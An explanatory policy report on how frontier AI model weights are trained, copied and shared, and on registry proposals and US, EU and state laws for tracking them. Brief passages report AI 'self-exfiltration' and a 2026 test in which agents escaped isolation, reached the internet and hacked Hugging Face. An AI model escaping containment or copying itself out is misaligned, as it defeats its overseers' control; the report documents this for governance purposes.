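# Registering and controlling access to frontier AI model weights

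## What are model weights, and why is it hard to keep track of them?

Model weights, also called parameters, are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. A modern language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding agents, has billions or trillions of them, stored in an ordinary computer file. Anyone who has the file and enough suitable chips can run the model. Producing the weights of a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, takes thousands of chips and months of work. Policy researchers have therefore asked whether governments could treat these files like other valuable or dangerous goods, with a registered identity, a known holder and rules on transfer.

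### From a corpus to a file

Training begins with a corpus, the text, images, code or other data from which the model learns. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's technical report on a family of models, describes a corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The corpus contains mathematics, code, web pages and long documents such as scientific papers. DeepSeek filtered out web pages that software had generated in bulk.

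The weights start out random. The developer feeds in a batch of text, and the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. The training software compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows, calculates which direction each weight must move to make that token more likely, and shifts every weight slightly in that direction. It then repeats the process with the next batch. DeepSeek's largest model, V4-Pro, was trained on 33 trillion tokens in batches of up to 94.4 million, or at least 350,000 rounds of adjustment. This long first stage is called pre-training. The next stage, post-training, uses smaller amounts of selected material. The model first trains on examples of good answers, then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the attempts that succeed.

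To run the finished model, computers load the weights into memory and pass the user's text through them once for each new token of the answer. This does not change the weights, so the file contains no record of who has used it or for what. The person running the model also doesn't need the training corpus.

### Counting the computing work

The computing work in training, or compute, has a standard unit, the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page of a research group that keeps a database of AI models, passing one token forward through a model takes about two operations per parameter. Training adds a backward pass, which works out the adjustments and costs twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

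training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The formula needs a correction for many large models, because they use only some of their parameters on each token. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, but it sends each token through a small selection of its sub-networks ("experts") and so uses only 49 billion. Epoch AI counts only these active parameters, and so does *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data that applies the formula to a range of open models. For V4-Pro, the formula gives 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Running the model takes a third as much compute per token as training it, so the same compute would generate about 100 trillion tokens.

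Lawmakers use this figure to set compute thresholds, which are amounts of training compute above which legal duties apply. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the thresholds work under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. Above 10^23 FLOP, a model that generates language, or that makes images or video from text, normally counts as general-purpose. Above 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that it is among the most advanced. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. The Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, but compute combines model size and data in one number, and developers can estimate it before training starts.

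The European compute threshold is so imprecise that an honest developer could put V4-Pro on either side of it. The model's pre-training falls 3% short of the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission accepts estimates that are off by up to 30%. Post-training also counts towards the total, and reinforcement learning uses more compute per token than pre-training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts a forward pass to generate each attempt, another to check it against a reference copy of the model, and the usual training compute. If the two copies are the same size, that is about ten operations per parameter per token instead of six.

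The number of models above any fixed threshold of training compute also grows quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. On current trends, it expects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

### The size of the file

A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up about 2 terabytes. It fits on a single consumer hard drive, and a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer it in under half an hour. Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, has a trillion parameters. Franzen (2026) reported in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that Mistral trained it on 4,000 Nvidia processors over roughly two months.

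Developers can also shrink the file by storing each number less precisely. DeepSeek stores V4-Pro's expert weights, which make up most of the model, at four bits (half a byte) each. At that precision, a trillion parameters take up half a terabyte.

A hard drive can store such a model, but running it requires enough fast memory to hold all the parameters, including those not used for a given token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Mixtral, an older model that needs memory for 47 billion parameters although it uses only 13 billion for each token. Holding a 2-terabyte file in memory takes at least 25 of the 80-gigabyte chips that were standard a few years ago. Buying that many is a major expense for an individual but a small one for a company or a state, and it is a tiny fraction of what training required.

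### Three ways a model reaches other people

The Commission's guidelines list nine ways of putting a model on the European market, from a chatbot on a website to a physical copy. These fall into three groups according to who ends up holding the file, which is what matters for keeping track of weights.

With hosted access, the developer keeps the weights on servers it controls, and customers send requests through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. Vagle (2026) notes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that the leading American companies have traditionally worked this way. The developer can monitor how people use the model, change the model, or cut off a customer's access.

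A developer can also transfer the weights to a partner, such as a cloud company that serves the model to its own customers, or a bank or ministry that wants to run the model on its own machines. At least two organisations then hold the file, and the developer depends on the partner's security and on the contract between them.

A developer shares weights most widely by publishing them on a public site, where anyone may download them. A model released this way is called an open-weight model. The developer can take the page down later, but it cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

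A model can go from hosted access to published weights within weeks. Mistral opened Large 4 to users as a hosted preview on 6 October 2026. By 29 October the weights were on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026). Mistral promoted the model to customers as one they could run and adapt themselves, without depending on a supplier whose rules might change. That independence would also make it hard for a regulator to see where the model is and how it is used.

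### Derivative models and distillation

A person who holds a model's weights can modify them to make a new model, called a derivative model, most often through further training. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), for example, describes post-training that adjusts every parameter of the DeepSeek-V4 models on a cluster of Huawei's Ascend chips. Other methods merge the weights of several models or store a model's weights at lower precision. The Commission admits that such techniques make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins.

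The Commission counts whatever the original developer does after pre-training begins as part of the same model. An outsider who modifies the model becomes its legal provider only if the change is significant. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For V4-Pro, a third would mean further training on something like 11 trillion tokens. The Commission expects few modifications to reach that level for now, so most people who alter a model will not take on a provider's duties for the result.

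Distillation can pass on some of a model's abilities without access to its weights, by training another model, the student, on the outputs of the first, the teacher. DeepSeek used it internally. It trained separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to bring its token probabilities closer to the specialists' on answers it had written itself. An outsider with only hosted access usually sees text and not the full probabilities, but can still collect a large number of answers and train on those. Compute rules may not reflect this link between the models either, because the Commission lets developers leave out the compute used to train the teacher. A student of a very large model can therefore stay below a threshold that its teacher far exceeds.

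### Weights as a governed asset

A "governed asset" here is an object that meets four conditions: an authority can identify it, the authority knows its custodian (the person or company that holds it and is responsible for its security), any transfer needs permission, and the custodian must report a loss.

An advanced AI chip could meet all four with ordinary administrative effort. Few factories can make one, and it can carry a serial number. It is in one place at a time, so a seller who ships it no longer has it. Theft leaves an empty slot in a rack, and an inspector who doubts the records can count the chips in person.

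A cryptographic hash, a short code that software computes from a file, can identify an exact copy of a model's weights. The hash changes completely if any part of the file changes, and two files with the same hash are, for practical purposes, the same file. But a hash can't identify weights that have been altered even trivially, and developers alter them all the time. Mistral put Large 4 through three more weeks of reinforcement learning between the preview and the release, which raised its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, from 28% to 41%. The two versions share a name, and on the Commission's reading they are one model, yet their hashes would differ. Somebody who stole the weights and rounded off the numbers would also have a file with a new hash and nearly the same abilities. Researchers have developed tests of origin that look for traits less easily changed than a hash.

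Whether an authority can know who holds a model's weights depends on how the developer makes the model available. If the developer offers only hosted access, the holders are the developer and perhaps a cloud company, and both have strong commercial reasons to guard the weights. Each partner that receives the weights is another holder to track. Once the weights are published, nobody can identify everyone who has a copy.

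The permission condition is hard to enforce. A law can forbid unlicensed transfers, but transferring weights only means making another copy, which doesn't have to pass through a port or customs check where an official could ask for the licence. Preventing unlicensed copies therefore depends on the custodian's own security.

Theft of model weights is hard to report because copying a file leaves the original in place. The custodian may discover the theft from network logs, or when the copy turns up somewhere, or never. European law already comes close to requiring such reports. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules, expects makers of the most capable models to report serious security breaches, including the theft of parameters and "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out, but this duty can begin only once somebody notices the breach.

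All of these difficulties arise because weights can be copied. An authority could inspect every registered copy of a model, confirm that each is in place with the correct hash, and still not know whether another copy is running in a different country. Counting chips can reveal that some are missing, but counting weights can't reveal an unregistered copy, because all the registered copies are still there.

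Registration can still be useful. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) points to existing registers for hazardous things, including the US Federal Select Agent Program, which covers dangerous pathogens and toxins. Pathogens are a closer comparison for weights than chips are, because a laboratory can grow a new stock from a small sample. The programme records which organisations hold each agent, who has access to it and how they secure it, and backs this up with inspections and background checks. It focuses on how known holders behave. A register of unpublished frontier weights could work similarly, because few organisations hold them so far. Heavy use of an unregistered copy would also require many chips, so records of computing power might reveal it.

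### Developers, models or copies

A registry could list developers, models, or copies of the weights. A list of developers is the easiest to keep because there are few at the frontier, and a registered company has an address and can be sued. A list of models is longer and needs a rule for deciding when a new version needs its own entry. A list of copies would show where each copy is and who is responsible for it.

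McKernon and colleagues propose "a centralized database of frontier AI models". Developers would report to it before public deployment, and related models would be grouped into families to reduce paperwork. A government could use this registry to find out which models exist and who made them, but not where the weights are. Only a list of copies could satisfy the custodian condition, and such a list would be practical only for models whose developers have not published the weights.

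Engineers use "model registry" to mean the internal software in which a team stores successive versions of its own models, records which data and settings produced each one, and marks the version now in service. A developer who keeps this software up to date could fill in an official registration form in an afternoon. But the developer writes all the entries and can change them, whereas a public authority, or someone acting for it, keeps an official registry, and leaving a model out has legal consequences.

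## What would a registry of frontier models contain?

In July 2023, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4, Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (2023) that governments keep an official list of the largest generative models. They complained that governments knew only what the companies chose to tell them. Hadfield is a legal scholar who had advised OpenAI on policy since 2018, Cuéllar is a former justice of California's Supreme Court, and O'Reilly is a technology publisher.

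Under the plan, anyone developing a model slightly more capable than GPT-4 would confidentially describe its size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to a government office. The developer would keep the weights and data files. In the United States, the office could be part of the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security. The model would not have to pass any test, but a developer that filed misleading information could lose its registration. The plan would also outlaw the use of unregistered models.

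### Which models would qualify

McKernon and colleagues, with Hadfield as a co-author, turned this outline into a full design in 2024. They wanted thresholds just above the models then on the market, so that nobody would have to file paperwork for old ones. In their worked example, a model qualifies if it meets any one of these conditions:

- at least 10^26 FLOP of training compute
- at least 10^14 tokens of training data
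- at least 10^12 parameters active while it runs
- at least 10^23 FLOP, if the model was trained mainly on data from a high-risk field or has been shown to make dangerous work in one easier (the fields are nuclear technology, chemical weapons, biology, cyberattacks, and AI that copies or improves itself)

The parameter condition adds little to the compute condition. By the usual formula for training compute, a model with 10^12 active parameters passes 10^26 FLOP after 17 trillion tokens, about half of what DeepSeek's V4-Pro was trained on. The token condition covers fairly small models trained on a very large amount of data. A model with V4-Pro's 49 billion active parameters would reach 10^14 tokens at 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP, well under the compute threshold. V4-Pro meets none of the three general conditions, so its developer would have to register it only if someone showed that it made something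 like cyberattacks easier.

These compute thresholds become outdated quickly. McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves every eight or nine months. If that trend has held since they published in September 2024, a level of ability that took 10^26 FLOP to reach then takes only about 10^25 now. They expected the thresholds to need continual revision and hoped tests of dangerous capabilities would eventually replace them.

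### What the developer would report

The design has about a dozen fields.

| Field | What the developer reports | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Legal name, registration number, address, emergency contact | The developer must be a legal entity |
| Model | Family name, unique name for each version, release date, whether it is still on the market | |
| Openness | Licence; whether users can obtain the weights, training data or source code | |
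| Size | Total parameters and average number active | Total accurate to 10% |
| Compute | FLOP for training, including later retraining and fine-tuning | Accurate to 10% |
| Training data | Number of tokens; types of data, picked from a list | Tokens accurate to 5%; no sources at first |
| Architecture | General type, number and kinds of layers, kinds of input and output | Too little detail to copy the model |
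| Hardware | Total capacity of the computing clusters; own machines or cloud, and which cloud provider | No locations |
| Security | Measures protecting the weights, data and source code | |
| Evaluations | Methods and results of tests the developer has run | No particular test required |
| Use | Purpose and main alternative uses, in plain language | |
| Monitoring | What the developer tracks after release and what triggers a response | |

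Several of the limits are concessions to developers. The report's summary lists the provenance of training data among the fields, but the detailed recommendations omit it because developers guard their sources and fear lawsuits over them. McKernon and colleagues leave out the location of data centres because a leak could help saboteurs. A developer who runs few tests would have few bad results to report in the evaluation field. McKernon and colleagues accept this drawback because they considered the tests available in 2024 too immature to make compulsory.

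### When to register, and when to update

Developers would register a model before giving the public access to it, whether through an API or by publishing the weights. American drug companies must register earlier, before a new drug enters clinical trials, and pesticide makers must register before manufacturing starts. McKernon and colleagues decided against early filing because the figures would be unreliable and many models never reach the public. They concede that a model can do harm before release, for example if its weights leak. Filing only at release leaves a serious gap for anyone tracking weights, because weights are worth stealing as soon as training ends, and a developer who used a model only internally would never have to register it.

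To keep updates manageable, one entry could cover a whole family of models. It would describe the most capable version by size, compute, training data and dangerous capabilities. A new version would need a full filing if it exceeded the previous best by 20% on any of these; otherwise, the developer would report only the new version's name. A version released more than two years after the first registration would start a new family, and developers would check their entries twice a year. If the 20% rule is read literally, four successive increases of 19% would double a model's size without a full filing. The twice-yearly check should catch this, though possibly months late.

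Developers could save work by putting all their models into one family. To discourage this, McKernon and colleagues want all members of a family to share the same security requirements and the same degree of openness. If Mistral Large 4 had been subject to these rules, its hosted preview and its published weights would have belonged to different families, so the registry would at least have recorded that the weights were now public.

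### Registering agents as well as models

*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) restates the case for a model registry and also proposes one for AI agents. Hadfield explains that the model registry's threshold marks the point where governments can no longer see what is being built, which may not be where the danger begins. She leaves open whether a business that downloads an open-weight model for its own use should have to check that the model is registered, partly because such models were then much smaller than GPT-4. That reason is weaker now that some open-weight models have more than a trillion parameters.

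An agent is a program built on one or more models that takes general instructions, makes a plan and acts on it, for instance by placing orders or signing contracts. Someone who loses money to an agent needs to know whom to sue. Companies already have to register a name and an address where they accept legal papers, and Hadfield wants something similar for agents. This record would have to be public because the injured party needs it.

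Agents are hard to tell apart. In *How to Count AIs* (2026), Arbel, Goldstein and Salib point out that agents can copy themselves, split and merge, and that what looks like one agent is often several instances running on different models. They argue that the law needs at least a "thin" identity, which ties each action to a human principal.

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a registry design that came out of a workshop in August 2026. An independent registry would link each AI agent to a responsible person or company and give the agent a pseudonymous identifier. People who deal with the agent would see only the identifier, like a licence plate, and could ask the registry to trace the owner if something went wrong. A separate profile would record what the agent is authorised to do and which AI models it runs on. The system would also need to track agents as they are copied and merged.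 It could start as a voluntary scheme, without new legislation.

The list of underlying models could connect the two registers. An investigator could trace a harmful act to the agent, then to its model, and then to the developer. But this would work only if the agent's profile were accurate. A person running an agent on stolen weights would have a strong reason to name a different model, and neither register would hold anything to compare with the actual file.

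### What governments would gain

The first claimed benefit is visibility, but how much a government would learn depends on the developer. DeepSeek has already published V4-Pro's size, token count and architecture, so officials would learn little from having them registered. They would learn much more from developers who keep such details secret. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly expected most of those who register to be harmless, and hoped that evading registration would draw attention to those who are not. That would work only if the authority had another way to discover unregistered models.

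Even willing organisations fill in registers badly. In 2020 a US executive order required federal agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses. At most half of the agencies known to use AI did so, and the border agency at first left out its facial recognition system because it did not class the system as AI. Numerical thresholds would avoid some of these arguments over definitions, which is a point in favour of the 2024 design.

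The most certain benefit of a registry is that it would name a party responsible for each model. An official who learns of a dangerous flaw would have an emergency number to call, and a court would have an address for serving legal papers. For a hosted model, the registered developer is also the party that can fix the flaw. But if another company modifies published weights and sells the result, the original entry identifies a developer who no longer controls the model.

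McKernon and colleagues also see the registry as a base for later rules. They deny that it is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but the measures they say it could support include licensing, compulsory audits and mandatory off-switches. A developer might reasonably give that list more weight than the denial. Later rules could draw only on the information the registry had collected. Regulators could use the evaluation field to require tighter security for models that could help make biological weapons. To enforce a rule on exporting weights, they would need to know where the weights are, which the 2024 design would not record.

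### A public or a confidential registry

Convergence Analysis, the research group that published the 2024 design, notes that some AI registries are open to the public and others only to regulators. The draft European law of 2023 would have put details of large models in a public database. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly wanted the details kept within government to protect trade secrets. McKernon and colleagues add that published test results can show an attacker which dangerous tasks a model is good at and how to get round its safeguards. They also expect a confidential registry to meet less resistance and so to start sooner. As a compromise, they propose a public search page that shows only whether a model is registered.

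Secrecy has drawbacks too. Outsiders can't correct a record they can't see. Academic researchers noticed that the border agency's facial recognition system was missing from the public inventory, where it later appeared. A confidential database is also an attractive target for thieves. McKernon and colleagues cite the theft of 22.1 million records from the US government's personnel office, discovered in 2015.

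To help keep track of weights, a registry should publish each model's hash, which would reveal nothing about the weights and would let anyone check whether a file was an exact copy. It should keep private the list of who holds the weights and where, because publishing that would help thieves find them.

### Could anyone check the entries?

According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), a survey of unsolved technical questions, it is unclear what a registry should store about a product such as ChatGPT or how anyone could verify that information. Such a product combines several models with filters on inputs and outputs, and its developer changes the parts often. Mathematical methods for proving how a model behaves become impractical at the size of current models, and verifying a model's architecture or training procedure remains an open problem even with full access.

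The registry's supporters rely on penalties to keep developers honest. Tax offices also work mostly from declarations and punish the false ones they find. Some entries would be fairly easy to check. An inspector with the weights file could count the model's parameters, but could not tell from the file how many tokens went into training. It would be harder to show that the model serving customers runs on the same file the inspector has.

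The survey describes a possible way to do that. The developer loads the whole system into secure hardware that can certify what it is running. After an auditor tests the system, the hardware issues a certificate, which goes into a public register. Each answer a user receives also comes with a certificate, and if it doesn't match the one in the register, the system has changed since the audit. At present this is too slow and costly for all but a few critical systems, and developers may update their models faster than auditors can test them. The objection is therefore serious for a registry meant to certify how models behave, but less so for one that records who made each model.

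### Registering the developer instead

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that rules should apply to large AI companies, whatever the properties of their individual models. Their main example is o1-mini, which OpenAI released in September 2024. It was almost certainly too small to reach the usual compute thresholds, yet it beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Models of this kind also do better when given more computing time to answer a question, so training compute has become a worse guide to what they can do.

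It is unclear whether a developer measuring training compute should include the compute used to generate artificial training data or the compute used in failed training runs. Some dangers, such as a disloyal employee or the theft of a valuable training method, also aren't tied to any single model.

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, as an illustration, covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. Each company would report regularly on dangerous capabilities in any model it was "training, storing, or deploying", which would include models kept for internal use. McKernon and colleagues leave those models out.

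The obvious way to evade a spending threshold is to split the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already have ways of treating related firms as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that a split would be easy to notice. They have no good answer for dangerous models made by smaller developers. Mistral's two-month training run for Large 4 took roughly 6 million processor-hours. Even at $10 an hour, a similar run would cost $60 million, which is far below the threshold. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP might also miss such a model.

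The two approaches can be combined, because deciding who must file is separate from deciding what goes in the filing. A spending or compute test could pick out the companies, and each company could then list its models. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves consider covering every developer that has trained at least one model above 10^26 FLOP. Ball and Ramakrishnan count it as an advantage that a company-based law would not need to define where one model ends and the next begins, but a registry of weights would need to, because a report of stolen weights has to identify them. The registry would also need to cover companies that hold copies of weights without developing models, such as a cloud provider or a bank.

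### Which fields identify the weights or their holder?

Most of the fields in the 2024 design, including purpose, test results, token count and compute, are useful for judging a model, but someone who found an unlabelled file of weights could not use them to identify it. An expert could match the file's architecture and parameter count against the register to narrow it down to a family of models. These fields would not distinguish models within a family, since a fine-tuned version of V4-Pro would normally have the same layers and the same 1.6 trillion parameters as the original.

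Nothing attaches the unique version name and registry number to the model file. One of Hadfield's precedents is the vehicle identification number, which a manufacturer stamps on the car itself. A model's number would be in the register and perhaps on the developer's website, and a thief could easily rename the file. McKernon and colleagues do not ask for a hash of the file. Adding one for each released version would take almost no effort, because a good server can compute the hash of a 2-terabyte file in under an hour.

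The organisation field names the developer, and the hardware field names any cloud provider, which probably has a copy of the weights too. No field records how many copies exist, which partners have one or when a copy is transferred. The US executive order of 2023 went further by requiring developers to report who owned and possessed the weights. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu also suggest that companies regularly report how many employees have access to the weights, which would indicate how exposed a copy is but not where it is.

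The registry would therefore need a new custodian field. For each version of a model, the developer would name every organisation holding a copy of the weights and notify the registry when the list changed. This would work only while the weights were unpublished.

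## Which governments already keep records of frontier models?

Several governments already require AI companies to file records, but most of these records cover companies or services, and very few cover weights. New York and Illinois will start listing large AI developers on 1 January 2027, and a bill in Congress would create a federal list. The European Union requires developers to notify it of the models that took the most compute to train. China requires a filing for generative AI services offered to the public. The US government once asked companies who held their weights, under an executive order that lasted less than fifteen months.

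### The American order of 2023

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required any company developing or planning to develop a powerful general-purpose model to report to the Department of Commerce. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government demand information from industry. The reporting threshold was 10^26 FLOP of training compute, or 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data.

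Companies had to describe their training plans, the results of their safety tests, the "ownership and possession" of the weights, and the measures protecting them. Reporting possession effectively meant naming the custodians. If a developer had given a copy to a cloud company, a complete answer would have named both companies, since both possessed the weights even though only the developer owned them. The order also required companies to report the location of very large computing clusters, so officials could have compared where weights were supposed to be with where they could be run.

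These reports never became routine. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, proposed a rule requiring them every quarter. It had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. State laws passed since then are harder to undo, but they require less information about weights.

### California: reports but no list

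The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers every "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained or started to train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP. It places heavier duties on large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Most of the information goes on the company's own website. When a frontier developer releases a new model, it must publish the release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A large developer must also publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised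 changes or transfers. The company may black out trade secrets and security details. It must keep the full text for five years but doesn't have to send it to the state.

California receives two kinds of report through a confidential portal, described on the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). One covers serious incidents. The other, which large developers normally submit every three months, summarises any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. According to the National Law Review, Cal OES will start publishing anonymised annual summaries of incidents by January 2027, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

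The quarterly summaries partly fill a gap in McKernon and colleagues' design, which covered only publicly released models. California officials could learn about a dangerous unreleased model from them. But officials have no list of the companies that should be reporting, so they could easily overlook one that never does. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to carrying out the law, treats which companies to cover as one of California's important early choices. Cuéllar, who helped propose a national registry in 2023, co-wrote it.

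### New York and Illinois: lists of developers

New York adopted nearly the same definitions and added a register. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current "disclosure statement" (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). The company files the statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The duty covers developing and operating a model, so it applies even if the company only uses the model internally.

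The statement must give:

- every name under which the company does business
- its main address and each office in New York
- its owners
- three people whom officials can contact

A privately held company must name everyone who holds a stake of 5% or more, or who held one in the past five years. A publicly traded company must name only owners with at least 50%. Few publicly traded companies have such an owner, so a developer that went public would usually have nobody to name.

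A developer must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes or a frontier model gets a new owner. The office will publish a list of the developers that have filed and divide its running costs among them. Like the 2023 registry proposal, the law sets no safety test for registration.

The specific penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is about 0.07% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. The attorney general can also seek up to $1 million for a first failure to submit a required document and $3 million for each later one, and these penalties probably apply to the disclosure statement too. Large developers are likely to file anyway, because the form is short and contains little they would want to hide.

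Illinois copied the register almost word for word. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's law on 6 July 2026. The engrossed bill, an earlier version of the law published by the Illinois General Assembly as the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires developers to file with the state's emergency management agency and renew every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the filing duty starts on 1 January 2027, and that the duties to publish a safety framework and undergo audits start a year later. The law firm argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, since developers of advanced models operate across the country.

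The Illinois audits could reveal more about weights than the register does. Each year, an independent auditor would check whether a large developer complies with the framework rules. The auditor would have access to all the material reasonably needed, including unredacted documents. If the developer had promised in its framework to keep an inventory of every copy of the weights, the auditor could ask to see that inventory. But the bill doesn't require such a promise, and the state would receive only a redacted report.

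### What the state registers leave out

Neither state requires a developer's statement to name any models. Under the rule on transferring ownership, a developer must renew its statement when it sells a model, even if the statement never mentioned that model. The rule also wouldn't cover most movements of weights. If a developer licenses a copy to a bank, the developer still owns the model, so the rule doesn't require a new filing.

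The bank probably doesn't have to file either. The duty applies to large frontier developers, and New York's definition of a frontier developer refers to the compute that the company itself used for training. A company that downloads a frontier model and modifies it using little compute would also fall outside that definition. The penalty clause is less clear because, in both states, it applies to "any person" who operates a "large frontier model", a term that neither text defines. A court might have to decide whether that includes a customer running a licensed copy, but the simpler reading is that the drafters meant a large developer's model.

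New York could add the missing information without passing another law. The disclosure statement must contain "all the information required by the office", and the office may make further rules on reporting. The office could reasonably ask each developer to list its models, give a hash for each released version and name the organisations holding copies. A developer might object that this goes beyond the identity and contact details listed in the law, and a court could agree. The engrossed Illinois bill has similar wording about the disclosure statement but doesn't include New York's broad power to make further reporting rules.

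### When a theft must be reported

None of the three state laws requires a developer to report every theft of model weights. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or removal of the weights, is a "critical safety incident" under these laws only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Developers must report such an incident within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. They must report an imminent danger to life to an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

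A developer that discovers the theft of a model doesn't have to report a critical safety incident if nobody has been hurt. If a thief copies a model in March and somebody uses the copy in a fatal attack in November, the duty to report begins in November, even if the developer discovered the theft the week it happened. By then the thief has had eight months to pass the file on. European rules on reporting theft are stricter.

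The same condition limits reports of models that escape control. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026 during an OpenAI test of cyberattack skills. The agents were mostly copies of an unreleased research model, with some of their safeguards switched off for the test. They were supposed to be isolated from one another, but found a way to communicate, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face. Under the state laws, loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developer in ways that greatly increase catastrophic risk, but it might not apply to this kind of behaviour.

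Narayan proposes that New York share its confidential safety reports with other states through an existing platform for financial regulators. The RAISE Act already allows the state to pass incident reports and risk summaries to other government bodies. Sharing the reports would help officials compare information about the same company, but they would still have no record of where its weights were.

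### Voluntary review in Washington

US federal officials rely on cooperation from developers. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of frontier models but exempted open-weight ones. *A view from DC a bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, a commentary from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, described the order as a shift towards overseeing the most powerful models, at least for national security.

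A developer that takes part in a voluntary review might show officials more than it would put on a registration form. But developers can legally decline, so officials can't infer anything from a developer's absence. These reviews can help the government understand a particular model, but they can't give it a complete list of models. Agreeing to a review also doesn't commit a company to reporting each later copy of the weights.

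A bill introduced in the US House on 25 June 2026 would require developers to report dangerous capabilities in frontier models, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Another proposal, the MONITOR Act, involves licensing, which generally gives an authority more power than registration does because the authority can refuse or withdraw permission. The FRONTIER Act is closer to the state laws.

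### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced the bill with four co-sponsors. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred it to committee on 23 July 2026. As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give the job of receiving reports and registrations to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It divides developers into three tiers, each with all the duties of the tier below:

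- **Frontier developers** have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP or started to. They would publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents.
- **Large frontier developers** have also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. They would register, publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year.
- **Very large frontier developers** have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. They would also retain a licensed outside organisation to assess their safety measures continually.

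The spending test resembles Ball and Ramakrishnan's, but the bill's threshold for registration is equivalent to a third of their $1 billion a year. The test would cover a company that spends heavily but earns too little to meet the states' $500 million test. A company with less than $50 million in revenue would not have to register, however much it spent, but it would have to publish model reports and report incidents.

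The registration form has the same fields as New York's (names, addresses, owners and contacts), so it wouldn't identify any weights or record who had a copy. A developer would renew its registration every year, or when ownership of a frontier model changed. The department would publish a list of registered developers, and the penalty for failing to register would be $10,000 a day, ten times New York's.

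The government would also learn more about weights from other parts of the bill. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights would count as a serious incident even if nobody was hurt, and developers would have to report it within 72 hours of learning enough to believe it had happened. Loss of control would also count without an injury. In both respects, the bill is much better than the state laws for tracking weights.

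The bill would also create a record of some weight releases. "Releasing a model weight" can count as a substantial modification if it requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk, and the developer would then have to publish a new model report. Mistral's move from a hosted preview to published weights is the kind of change this clause describes, though the bill would apply only if the model had passed 10^26 FLOP.

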